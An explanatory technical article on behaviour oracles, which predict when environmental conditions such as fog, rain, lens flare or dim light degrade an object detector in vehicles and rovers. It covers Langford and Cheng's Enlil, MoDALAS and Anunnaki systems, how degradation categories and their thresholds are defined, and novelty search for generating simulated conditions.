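# Behaviour oracles for detecting when the environment degrades machine vision

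## What a behaviour oracle does

A behaviour oracle is a model that predicts how well another model is performing under current conditions. In machine vision it runs beside an object detector, the component that finds pedestrians, vehicles and other objects in camera images. The oracle takes the same images as input and predicts how much dim light, glare, fog, dust or rain is reducing the detector's performance. A vehicle can use that prediction to decide whether to slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Michael Austin Langford and Betty Cheng at Michigan State University proposed the idea for vehicles and robots whose safety depends on neural networks.

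A behaviour oracle is needed because a detector can fail without reporting an error. Suppose a rover is carrying tools across a building site at dusk and a worker steps into its path. The detector would draw a box around the worker in good light, but in dim light it may draw nothing, and its output then looks the same as it would for an empty path. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) describe such failures as silent because the planning software receives no indication that an object is missing. During development, engineers catch these errors by comparing the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand, called the "ground truth", but a moving vehicle has no ground truth to compare against.

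Detectors attach a confidence score to each box, but a missed object may have no box, and so no score. Yatbaz and colleagues tested confidence as a warning signal on a detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner, instead of a camera. The lower a frame's highest score, the more suspicious they considered it. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 contained at least one missed object in the corridor ahead of the vehicle. A frame with a miss ranked as more suspicious than a frame without one only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They think this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more chances of one high score. Using only the highest score is crude, so other ways of using confidence might work better.

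### What an object detector outputs

For each image, an object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a score. Engineers set a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more real objects but also keeps more false detections. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the hand-drawn box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

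Three measures summarise the result. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector with very poor recall cannot get a good F-score, even if its precision is high. The invented counts below show how the measures differ between daylight and dusk for the same 20 pedestrians.

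| | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians present | 20 | 20 |
| Found | 12 | 6 |
| Missed | 8 | 14 |
| False boxes | 4 | 2 |
| Precision | 12/16 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| F-score | 0.67 | 0.43 |

At dusk, the detector draws half as many boxes as in daylight, though each box is just as likely to be correct. It misses 14 pedestrians instead of 8, but nobody can tell from the output how many it missed.

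Something similar happens with real images. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them, without further training, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For YOLO11m, one of the stronger detectors, precision on pedestrians was 0.75 in clear weather and 0.74 at night, but recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36. The clear and night images come from different datasets, so differences in the streets and crowds may account for some of the drop.

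The same study measured calibration, meaning how closely the scores match the share of boxes that are correct. YOLO11m's calibration error was slightly smaller at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021). The calculation covers only the boxes that the detector draws, so a detector can have well-calibrated scores and still miss nearly two pedestrians in three.

### From test oracle to behaviour oracle

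The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where an engineer runs a program on some input and then has to decide whether the output is right. William Howden wrote in 1981, in a passage quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, that testing needs an external mechanism for checking output, which he called the test oracle. It might be a table of known answers, a calculation by hand or a design document. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect, a task that often falls to a human and so limits test automation.

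For an object detector, the hand-drawn boxes on validation images serve as the test oracle, but they exist only for images that somebody has already labelled. A behaviour oracle works without them because it estimates the detector's performance from the image instead of checking the detector's boxes. It predicts a behaviour category, which is a band of performance such as "little impact" or "compromised". This prediction applies to the current image and is not a forecast of later performance.

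Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, uses a street scene to show what a behaviour oracle does. The detector finds every vehicle in the clear image. When Langford adds a synthetic raindrop to the lens, the detector misses the vehicles behind the raindrop. The oracle locates the raindrop in the image and predicts that detection will fail.

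The prediction is statistical. Langford assigns each raindrop or fog density to a category by comparing the detector's recall over a whole set of validation images with and without that condition. A "compromised" verdict therefore means that the detector misses many more objects than usual in conditions like these, not that it has missed something in this particular image. The oracle should raise the alarm in thick fog even if the road is empty. It should not raise the alarm if the detector overlooks a child half hidden behind a parked car on a bright day, since nothing about the light or weather caused that error.

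A behaviour oracle, like a test oracle, can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes misses, where the tester believes a faulty program has passed, from false alarms, where the tester believes a correct program has failed. If a vehicle's oracle misses a failure, the vehicle keeps driving at normal speed with a detector that no longer works, while a false alarm makes it slow or stop unnecessarily.

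### Known unknowns and the operational design domain

Langford and Cheng intend the method for "known unknowns", conditions whose appearance engineers can describe and simulate but whose effect on the detector they do not know beforehand. For example, software can add fog to a photograph at any chosen density, but engineers do not know in advance at which density a particular detector will start to miss pedestrians.

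Langford's physical example was a small rover in dim light. Its detector, trained on 2,000 images of humans and deer, reached an F-score of 96.8% on 500 held-back validation images in normal lighting. The detector got worse as Langford dimmed the lights, and the high F-score did not show where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable light was. The oracle is meant to learn where such boundaries are. It can do so only for conditions that someone has thought to specify, so its training does not cover unforeseen hazards.

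Developers of automated vehicles already define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain types of road, speeds, hours and weather. If the domain includes light fog, the vehicle needs a way to tell when the fog is no longer light. For the camera, the relevant limit is the fog density at which the detector's recall becomes unacceptable. A behaviour oracle can help the vehicle check the written limit as it drives.

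### Bad weather, unfamiliar images and degraded detection

Three questions about a camera image are easy to confuse: whether the weather is bad, whether the image is unlike the training data, and whether the detector is performing worse. The answers often, but not always, agree, so a monitor built for one question can be mistaken for a monitor for another.

Bad weather does not always make detection worse overall. Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors in fog and clear weather, scoring each by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across thresholds and then averages over cars, buses, trucks and people. Three detectors did no worse in fog, and the other two lost 0.15% and 3%. By that measure, a weather sensor that triggered a stop in such fog would seem to be stopping the vehicle unnecessarily. For pedestrians alone, however, all five detectors lost between 9% and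 13%. The average hid this loss partly because it gives every class equal weight, and the detectors happened to score better on buses in fog, where the test images contained only 23 of them. Whether a detector is performing worse therefore depends on which objects matter, which is why one of Langford's categories specifically concerns missed pedestrians.

An object detector may work well on a sharp, sunlit photograph of a street unlike any in its training data. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn that out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data, may flag clean but novel scenes and let degraded images through. Object detection can also fail in fine weather, when a low sun causes lens flare or the lens is scratched.

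A behaviour oracle learns from the failures of one detector, and its predictions apply only to that detector. Some other monitors rate the quality of the image itself, so one monitor could serve many detectors. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for driver-assistance cameras. It is trained without data on any detector's failures. Its developers use a detector only afterwards, to check whether the monitor's warnings come before detection breaks down.

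In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) provide evidence that this difference matters. They too distinguish an unfamiliar input from a change in how the detector operates, and treat the reliability of individual predictions as a separate question. They applied 17 kinds of artificial degradation, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression, to photographs and measured how a person detector responded to each. Knowing whether two degradations belonged to the same family, such as blur or weather, barely helped to predict whether they affected the detector similarly, with a score of about 0.55 where 0.5 is chance. The best confidence threshold also fell from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 on pixelated ones, so a threshold tuned on clean images would discard many useful detections on pixelated ones. These results come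 from one small detector and simulated degradation, but they are still a good reason to measure the detector's response directly, since knowing the type of weather may reveal little about it.

### Why training on bad weather is not enough

Engineers who can simulate fog well enough to train an oracle should also use it to improve the detector. Langford does this with a companion tool, Enki, which searches for simulated conditions that produce varied behaviour in a network and adds them to its training data. Such training helps as long as the image still contains some trace of the pedestrian.

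An opaque dust cloud blocks the light from a person behind it, so no amount of training can enable a detector to find that person in the image. A careful human driver slows down on meeting such a cloud. To do the same, a vehicle has to recognise that its detector has stopped being useful, and extra training images do not give an ordinary detector a way to signal this. A better detector keeps working in thicker dust, so retraining moves the point at which detection fails but does not remove it. Retraining also leaves the old oracle out of date, because that oracle learned the failures of the earlier detector.

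### The Michigan State systems

Langford and Cheng introduced behaviour oracles in 2021 with a system called Enlil. It simulates an environmental condition at many settings, records how the detector performs at each, and trains the oracle on the results. Langford's dissertation describes tests of detectors for two public driving-image datasets, KITTI and Waymo, with simulated fog, lens flare, raindrops on the lens and falling rain.

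An oracle does not by itself change how a vehicle drives. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, October 2021) presents a framework that connects the oracle's output to a model of the system's requirements, so that a rover can change its behaviour when it can no longer rely on its detector. Langford, Chan and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2023.

The Anunnaki framework, which first appeared in the 2022 dissertation, splits the work among small independent programs. This lets developers run several oracles side by side, each for a different kind of interference, and swap in a detector retrained for rain when an oracle recognises rain. Langford, Zilberman and Cheng demonstrated the framework on a ground rover and an unmanned aircraft in *Anunnaki* (2024).

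## Specifying the conditions and the categories of degradation

Before training an oracle to recognise harmful fog, a developer has to specify what fog looks like and how much harm matters. Enlil, the Michigan State system that builds the oracles, needs four inputs. In Langford's terms, the operating specification lists the condition's parameters and their ranges, and the behaviour specification lists the performance measures. The behaviour categories divide those measures into bands, and the evaluation procedure sets out how to run the simulation and measure the detector. Enlil takes all four as given, so if the developer sets the category boundaries in the wrong place, an oracle can predict the categories accurately and still be of little use.

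### Parameters and ranges

Langford treats a condition as a function that alters a clean image:

x′ = T(g, x)

Here x is the clean image, g is a list of parameter values, and x′ is the same scene as it would look under the condition. Each choice of g is one context, so a large raindrop in the middle of the lens and a small one in the corner are two contexts of the same condition. Enlil's experiments on driving images used these ranges:

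| Condition | Parameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Density, intensity | 0 to 100% each |
| Raindrop on the lens | Horizontal and vertical position | Anywhere in the image |
| | Radius | 0 to 33% of image width |
| | Blur | 3 to 6% of image width |
| Falling rain | Angle | 45° to 135° |
| | Density, intensity | 0 to 100% each |
| | Random seed | 0 to 100 |

Lens flare needed seven parameters, including the position and size of the light source and the width of its halo. For the lighting around the small rover, Langford used hue, saturation and lightness, which describe the colour, vividness and brightness of the image.

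The range of each parameter needs to be chosen as carefully as the parameters themselves. KITTI images are 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high, so a raindrop of the largest permitted radius is taller than the image and, when centred, hides nearly two-thirds of it. In separate experiments on the same dataset, Langford capped the radius at 123 pixels, about a tenth of the image's width. An oracle trained on this narrower range has no examples of a lens mostly covered by water. Langford's experiments also varied brightness from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original image), which can darken a scene but cannot overexpose it. However, the rover's detector also got worse when a bright light shone from behind the camera or from behind the people.

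Some appearances fall outside the specification no matter which parameter ranges the developer chooses. Langford's simulated raindrops are round and stay still, while real ones can run down the lens in streaks. No combination of position, radius and blur produces a streak, so a developer who expects streaks has to write a different function.

### Severity scales for fog, rain and lighting

A fog density of 60% is meaningful only in the simulator that produced it. An operational design domain might instead allow driving when visibility exceeds 100 metres, and the percentage does not show whether a context meets that limit.

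Several works from 2026 grade fog by visibility. They rely on Koschmieder's model of fog, in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

t = e^(−βz)

where z is the object's distance and β is the thickness of the fog. The fog's own brightness makes up the rest, so distant objects fade first. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, has light, moderate and dense fog at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds fog to KITTI images at 75, 50 and 30 metres, partly to find where perception begins to degrade. The densest fog in one work is therefore the middle grade in the other.

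Even a visibility figure in metres needs a definition, because papers use different contrast thresholds. *FogDrive* defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast, which is about 3.0/β. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) uses 2%, which gives 3.912/β. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres by the first definition has a visibility of about 65 metres by the second.

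Fauzan and Surya also show that severity levels without units can mislead developers. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image corruptions, has five levels of fog, which they calculated correspond to visibilities between about 110 and 55 metres. They then tested how well five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could name a marked object. At every ImageNet-C level, accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of its value on clean images. When they simulated fog by visibility, accuracy fell halfway to chance only at 12 to 16 metres. A developer who stopped at level 5 would have concluded that fog hardly affects accuracy. These distances depend on estimated scene depth, and object detectors may fail at different visibilities, but a developer who tests a detector with numbered levels also risks stopping too early.

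Rainfall is measured in millimetres per hour, but test sites do not always produce the rate they set. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from CARISSMA, an outdoor rain facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In their own simulated rain field, which measured only 2.4 by 7.2 metres, rainfall was uneven under a single setting. The two test paths they preferred were equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 mm/h of real rain. Rainfall rate also omits drop size and does not describe a drop on the lens, for which Langford's position and radius are more informative.

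The natural unit for lighting is lux, which measures the light falling on a surface. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) has bands that include 3.5 to 20 lux, from the end of twilight to a public area with dark surroundings, and 100 to 1,000 lux, for overcast days. The bands are for judging whether people can read displays on the outside of a vehicle, and they leave gaps, so a street at 50 lux falls in none of them. They would also need adapting for a detector, because a camera's exposure time and gain change how bright a scene looks in the image. Langford's lightness parameter avoids this problem by describing the image itself, but a light meter cannot measure it.

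Dust and lens effects have less settled scales. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) grades dust by its average opacity over the image, at 10%, 30% and 50%. Another team could reproduce these levels fairly closely. The paper grades a mixture of bloom, lens flare and colour fringing only as low, medium and high.

Conditions also occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) maps a detector's sensitivity in a driving simulator over both fog density and the height of the sun. It reports significant degradation in dense fog and low light, particularly when something also blocks the view. Enlil's driving experiments handled fog, flare, raindrops and rainfall separately. To cover fog at dusk, a developer would have to put the parameters of both conditions into one specification.

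### How ISO 34503 and ISO 21448 describe conditions

ISO 34503 is an international standard for describing operational design domains. Its top-level categories are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of the taxonomy, including fog, airborne particles and rain graded in millimetres per hour. A developer could take the names and units for an operating specification from this standard, so that the oracle's contexts could be compared with the vehicle's written limits.

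ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. Xia and colleagues give rain as an example of a condition that can push a perception system past its performance limits and cause missed or false detections. Whether rain does so depends on the system. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) label road images and use the term "trigger conditions" for properties of the scene itself, such as a sign that is hard to read. They point out that the triggers in ISO 21448, by contrast, depend on the system.

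A behaviour oracle needs both an operating specification, which describes the environmental conditions, and behaviour categories, which describe how those conditions affect a particular detector. For example, fog with a visibility of 80 metres is an environmental condition for every vehicle on the road, but it triggers a failure only in vehicles whose detectors cannot handle it.

A written domain also has to specify how to treat unlisted conditions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM. In restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. Suppose a restrictive domain lists fog but not dust. The vehicle should not drive in dust, but an oracle trained only on fog has no category for dust and may treat a dusty image as clear. Something other than the oracle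 then has to enforce the restriction.

### Three sets of categories

Langford's dissertation contains a different set of categories for each of the three systems. All three compare the detector's performance with and without the simulated condition.

| | Enlil | MoDALAS | Anunnaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Overall recall and pedestrian recall | Overall recall | F-score |
| Best | Category 3, "expected successful detection": all other cases | Category 0, "little impact": loss under 5% | Category 0, no adverse effect: loss of 5% or less |
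| Middle | Category 2, "expected pedestrian misdetection": pedestrian recall falls by more than 1% | Category 1, "degraded": loss of 5% to under 10% | Category 1, "degraded": loss over 5% |
| Worst | Category 1, "expected object misdetection": overall recall falls by more than 5% | Category 2, "compromised": loss of 10% or more | "Compromised": loss over 10% |

Enlil and MoDALAS number their categories in opposite directions. In Enlil, category 1 is the worst result and category 3 is the best, while in MoDALAS category 0 is the best and category 1 is the middle band. Because MoDALAS uses oracles that Enlil builds, the two schemes could easily be mixed up. A controller written for MoDALAS would then treat Enlil's worst result as mild degradation and have no rule for category 3. Passing the category's name along with its number would prevent this.

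Enlil checks overall recall first and checks pedestrian detection only if overall recall has held up. Category 1 therefore gives no information about pedestrians, who may be detected as well as before or not at all. A context that hides half the pedestrians but few vehicles can fall into category 2, although it may be more dangerous than one that hides a few more vehicles and falls into category 1.

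Anunnaki's thresholds resemble those of MoDALAS, but they apply to the F-score instead of recall. The rover's detector started with a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 94.8%, for an F-score of 96.8%. Suppose dim light lowers recall to 86.8% and leaves precision unchanged. The 8-point loss of recall counts as "degraded" in MoDALAS, but the F-score falls by only about 4.3 points, which counts as no adverse effect in Anunnaki. Now suppose glare produces false boxes that lower precision to 88% while recall stays at 94.8%. The F-score falls by 5.5 points, which counts as degraded in Anunnaki, but MoDALAS would register no loss. Recall is the better choice if the main danger is hitting someone the detector missed. The F-score also reflects false detections, which can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, but for this detector it is only about half as sensitive to misses as recall is.

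### Why pedestrians need their own measure

Overall recall can hide a serious loss in a small group. For example, a set of validation images might contain 900 vehicles and 100 pedestrians. In clear weather, a detector finds 810 of the vehicles and 70 of the pedestrians, so its overall recall is 0.88. In fog, it still finds 810 vehicles but only 60 pedestrians. Pedestrian recall drops from 0.70 to 0.60, but overall recall drops only to 0.87.

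MoDALAS would classify this fog as "little impact". Enlil would classify it as "expected pedestrian misdetection", because the loss among pedestrians is far above 1%. If vehicle recall stayed the same, the detector would have to lose 50 of the 70 pedestrians it used to find before overall recall fell by 5 points.

If pedestrians make up a share s of all objects and nothing else changes, the overall loss is s times the pedestrian loss. The category then depends partly on the share of pedestrians in the validation images. A dataset of motorway scenes and a dataset of shopping streets could give the same detector different categories in the same fog.

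Real detectors can miss pedestrians while still finding vehicles. Mahin and colleagues show a night scene in which a detector finds a nearby vehicle but misses the pedestrians and buses around it. In their fog scene, the detector finds fewer objects than in clear weather but still finds large, distinctive vehicles. Single images cannot show how often such misses happen.

A threshold of 1% may be smaller than the measurement error. With 500 pedestrians in the validation set, 1 percentage point is five people. Suppose that in light fog a detector misses 15 pedestrians it used to find and finds 10 it used to miss. The net loss is five, but with 25 changed results the standard error is also about five, so a different sample of images could easily put this context on either side of the threshold. A developer who wants a threshold this strict needs a large number of pedestrians to measure it on.

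### Percentage points and relative loss

Langford gives the thresholds only as percentages, which could mean either percentage points or relative loss. The loss in percentage points is the clear-weather recall minus the recall under the condition, and the relative loss is that difference divided by the clear-weather recall.

If a detector's recall falls from 0.88 to 0.835, it has lost 4.5 percentage points, so by the first reading the context counts as "little impact" in MoDALAS. The relative loss is 0.045/0.88, or 5.1%, so by the second reading the same context is "degraded", and in Enlil's scheme it would fall in the worst category. MoDALAS defines its measure as the "change in recall", which suggests percentage points, but a developer who reuses the thresholds should write out the formula.

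The gap between the relative and absolute readings of a 5% loss grows as the starting recall falls. At a clear-weather recall of 0.95, a relative loss of 5% is 4.75 points, so the choice hardly matters. At 0.55, it is only 2.75 points. Pedestrians often have lower recall than vehicles, so the ambiguity affects their results more.

Both readings measure a loss from the detector's usual performance, and neither shows whether that performance was good enough. Langford's KITTI detector had a recall of 70% for pedestrians and cyclists on unaltered images. A verdict of "expected successful detection" means that recall should be close to that level, so the detector would still miss about three in ten. Langford's general formula for the categories compares recall with a fixed minimum, so a developer could require, for example, a pedestrian recall of at least 90% in all conditions. This detector would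 fail that requirement even in clear weather, and the developer would know to improve it before adding an oracle.

### What a label describes

Enlil measures recall over a whole set of images, so every training image made with a given context receives the same label, however well the detector performed on that image.

Averaging the loss over many images works reasonably well for a condition like fog, which affects the whole picture, but it can hide serious failures caused by a raindrop. Suppose a small drop sits near the right edge of the lens, where pedestrians seldom appear. In 97 of 100 images the drop covers nothing important, and in the other three it covers the only pedestrian. The average loss is 3 points, so MoDALAS labels all 100 images "little impact", including the three in which the pedestrian is hidden. An oracle that learns these labels perfectly will predict "little impact"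 for those three images.

Averaging also combines results for objects at different distances. Fog may leave pedestrians at 15 metres easy to find but hide those at 60 metres. Average recall then depends on how many near and far pedestrians the images contain. A slow rover and a fast car with the same detector would also get the same label. The developer could reduce this problem by measuring recall only for objects within the distance that matters to the vehicle.

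The choice of images also affects the baseline. Langford's general procedure applies each context to a subset of the detector's training images, but the description of the experiments mentions validation images. Validation images are safer because a detector usually performs better on images it has trained on, so the loss measured on training images may differ from the loss on a new street.

### What would justify a threshold

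Langford leaves the categories to the user, because they depend on the task, and suggests basing their number on how many different responses the vehicle can make. A rover that can only continue or stop does not need a middle category. This helps the user choose the number of categories, but not the limits between them. Langford does not calculate the 5% and 10% limits from speed, distance or risk, so they are best read as settings for a demonstration.

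A calculation of how much degradation is acceptable could start from stopping distance. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If its detector can find a pedestrian from 50 metres away in a given fog, the car can travel 29 metres, which takes 2.1 seconds, before it must begin to react. At 10 images a second, the detector gets about 21 chances to find the pedestrian in that time. At 100 km/h, the same car needs about 69 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who becomes detectable at 50 metres is already too close. The same fog can therefore be acceptable for this detector at 50 km/h and unacceptable at 100 km/h.

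The number of chances matters only if the misses are at least partly independent. Suppose recall for pedestrians in this range falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a loss that MoDALAS would classify as "compromised" if it applied to all objects. If every image were an independent trial, the probability of missing someone in all 21 would rise from about 4 in a billion to about 5 in 10 million, and the car could probably carry on. But if the detector misses a person in dark clothes in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next. In the extreme case, where the detector finds a person either in every image or in none, the probability of a complete miss rises from 40% to 50%.

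Recall over single images cannot distinguish these cases. To set a defensible threshold on recall, a developer would need to measure on video how long misses last at each distance, then decide what probability of missing a person altogether is tolerable at the vehicle's speed. The threshold would probably differ between a rover at walking pace and a car on a main road.

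## Generating examples of each category

After a developer sets the parameters and category boundaries, Enlil generates examples of each category by altering clear-weather photographs, since the driving datasets consist mostly of these.

### From a clear image to a labelled context

The simplest alterations change every pixel in the same way. For example, Langford dims an image by applying a single brightness factor with a standard image library. Raindrops are harder to simulate. Langford draws them by ray tracing, which follows light from the viewpoint back through the scene to its source, and treats each drop as a hemisphere. A real drop also bends light into the camera from outside its field of view, but the simulated drop lacks this light because a photograph does not record it. More detailed models of rain exist, but they take a lot of computing time on datasets of this size.

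None of these alterations moves anything in the scene, so the boxes that people drew on the clear image are still in the right place and Enlil can label contexts automatically. It runs the detector on a set of clear images, applies one context to all of them, runs the detector again and compares both results with the same boxes. Langford's KITTI detector, for example, finds 88% of all objects in clear images. If a fog lowered that to 80%, the loss would exceed 5%, so Enlil would label the fog "expected object misdetection". If overall recall fell only to 87% but pedestrian recall fell from 70% to 66%, Enlil would use the label "expected pedestrian misdetection".

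A person completely hidden by a raindrop still counts as present, which is right for measuring recall because the detector has failed to find someone who is there. But Langford advises developers to leave such images out when they use the same simulation to retrain a detector, because it would learn to draw boxes around people who are not visible.

### Why random sampling wastes effort

The obvious way to choose contexts is to draw each parameter at random from its range, which Langford calls Monte Carlo sampling. On KITTI images, 600 random fog contexts fell into the three categories in the ratio 25:1:7, or about 455 with object misdetection, 18 with pedestrian misdetection and 127 with successful detection. An oracle trained on this sample could never predict pedestrian misdetection and still be wrong about only 3% of the contexts.

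The scarce categories vary with the condition. Simulated rainfall on KITTI also caused mostly object misdetection, with a ratio of 19:1:1, but lens flare was mostly harmless, with a ratio of 1:1:15. On the small rover, random changes of hue, saturation and lightness cut the detector's F-score from 96.8% to 2%, so a random sample of lighting conditions would probably contain few harmless examples.

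These ratios depend partly on the ranges the developer chose. A range that stopped at a lower fog density would contain a larger share of harmless fog. The ratios also don't measure how often a vehicle would encounter each kind of fog on the road, since the random sampling makes every density equally likely.

Enlil has to run the detector on a whole set of altered images to label each context. Sampling until the rarest category had enough members and discarding the surplus from the others would therefore waste the detector runs used to label the surplus.

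### Novelty search and Enki

Enlil reduces this waste with a form of novelty search, a method that *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) credits to Lehman and Stanley. Most evolutionary algorithms keep the candidates that score best on some objective and breed new ones from them, whereas novelty search keeps those whose behaviour differs most from what it has already found. The standard example is a maze, where a search that rewards closeness to the exit can get stuck in a dead end beside it, while novelty search moves on to other parts of the maze.

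*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual measure of novelty, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. An archive of past behaviours can stop the search from revisiting them. According to the same paper, novelty search can get lost in unrestricted domains. This is less of a danger for simulated weather, where every parameter has a fixed range.

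Langford first applied the method to neural networks in Enki, the tool that generates training images to make a detector more robust. Enki stores two lists of numbers for each context. The "genome" holds the parameters, such as a raindrop's position and radius, and the "phenome" holds the network's measured behaviour, including F-scores, the share of neurons that become active and the pattern of active neurons. Enki compares only the phenomes, so two raindrops that look almost identical count as very different if only one of them disrupts the network.

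In one run on an image-recognition network, Enki started with raindrops scattered at random. After 30 generations, its archive contained mostly large drops near the centre of the image, where small changes in size and position produced the widest range of accuracy.

The KITTI detector's average recall was also lower on Enki's contexts than on random ones, by 6.3 percentage points for brightness, 3.1 for contrast, 7.2 for raindrops and 4.9 for all three combined. Langford also compared Enki with DeepTest, an earlier tool that searches for images that activate as many neurons as possible. Recall was 1.0 to 9.7 points lower on Enki's contexts than on DeepTest's. A likely reason is that darker and lower-contrast images activate fewer neurons, so a search for high activation moves away from the images that cause failures.

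Training on Enki's contexts improved the rover's detection. Under random lighting changes, a retrained detector reached an F-score of 60.7%, compared with 2% for the original. A second detector, retrained for raindrops, reached 87%, compared with 5% for the original.

An oracle needs a different mixture of examples from the one Enki produces. Enki spreads its contexts over the whole range of behaviour, but some categories, such as "expected pedestrian misdetection", cover only a narrow part of that range. An archive spread evenly over all behaviour could therefore contain very few examples of them.

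### How Enlil searches for contexts

Enlil solves this by building a separate archive for each category. To collect fogs that cause pedestrian misdetection, for example, it works as follows:

1. It creates a population of fog contexts with random densities and intensities.
2. It selects parents from the population, favouring the more novel contexts. Enki does this by comparing three contexts at a time.
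3. It recombines pairs of parents. A new fog might take its density from one parent and its intensity from the other.
4. It mutates the results by moving some parameters slightly up or down. In Enki's experiments, each parameter had a 14% chance of changing, by at most 20%.
5. It evaluates each new context by altering a set of images and running the detector on them.
6. It removes every context that falls outside the target category.
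7. It scores the remaining contexts for novelty, discards those below a threshold and adds the others to the archive. If the archive is too full, it drops the members that add least to its variety.

The contexts that pass the novelty threshold become the population for the next generation, and Enlil repeats steps 2 to 7 for a set number of generations.

Step 6 is the main addition to Enki's procedure. Enlil also puts the parameters into the phenome alongside the measured behaviour. Because all the contexts in one archive belong to the same category, much of the distance between them comes from their appearance. The archive should therefore contain fogs that look different but cause the same kind of failure.

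Some other methods add a novelty score to a score for a second aim. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this novelty-augmented optimisation and balances the two with a weight between 0 and 1. With such a sum, a very unusual fog could be selected despite having the wrong effect on the detector, whereas Enlil's filter would exclude it.

However, the filter can remove the entire initial population. Of 1,200 random lens flares on Waymo images, only about 1 in 59 caused object misdetection. At that rate, the filter would remove every flare in a random population of 50 about 43% of the time, because none would cause misdetection. Langford's published algorithm has no step for this case, so a developer who implements it would need to add one, such as drawing new random contexts until some pass the filter.

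### Calculating a novelty score

The novelty of a context with phenome p is its mean distance to the k nearest phenomes in the archive:

novelty(p) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Each d is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Enlil first scales all values to between 0 and 1, so that a parameter measured in pixels does not outweigh one measured as a fraction.

Suppose an archive for object misdetection holds four fogs, and the search produces a new one with density 0.60, intensity 0.50 and recall 0.60. These numbers are invented, and recall is the only behaviour measure.

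| Archived fog | Density | Intensity | Recall | Distance from the new fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The distance to fog A is √(0.10² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = √0.09 = 0.30. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours are A, D and B, so the novelty score is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.60)/3 = 0.40.

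A second candidate, with density 0.70, intensity 0.60 and recall 0.40, is nearly identical to A. Its three smallest distances are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.46, so its score is 0.31. With a threshold of 0.35, only the first candidate would enter the archive.

The score depends on how many parameters the developer specifies. Fog has only two, so a difference in recall strongly affects the score. Lens flare has seven, so differences in appearance can easily outweigh a difference in recall.

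### How much the search saves

Langford compared the two methods on KITTI and Waymo images, with archives of 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts. Enlil's archives held equal numbers from each category in every case. To build a balanced fog archive of 600 on KITTI, it generated 910 candidates, while random sampling would have needed a projected 4,500. The results for archives of 1,200 were:

| Dataset and condition | Random split (object misdetection : pedestrian misdetection : success) | Random samples needed (projected) | Enlil candidates |
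|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 19:1:6 | 15,285 | 1,691 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 1:1:13 | 6,286 | 1,431 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 1:1:4 | 2,712 | 1,428 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 19:1:1 | 8,581 | 1,581 |
| Waymo, fog | 6:2:1 | 3,650 | 1,437 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 1:8:50 | 24,233 | 1,409 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 1:3:16 | 8,103 | 1,421 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 9:1:1 | 4,362 | 1,473 |

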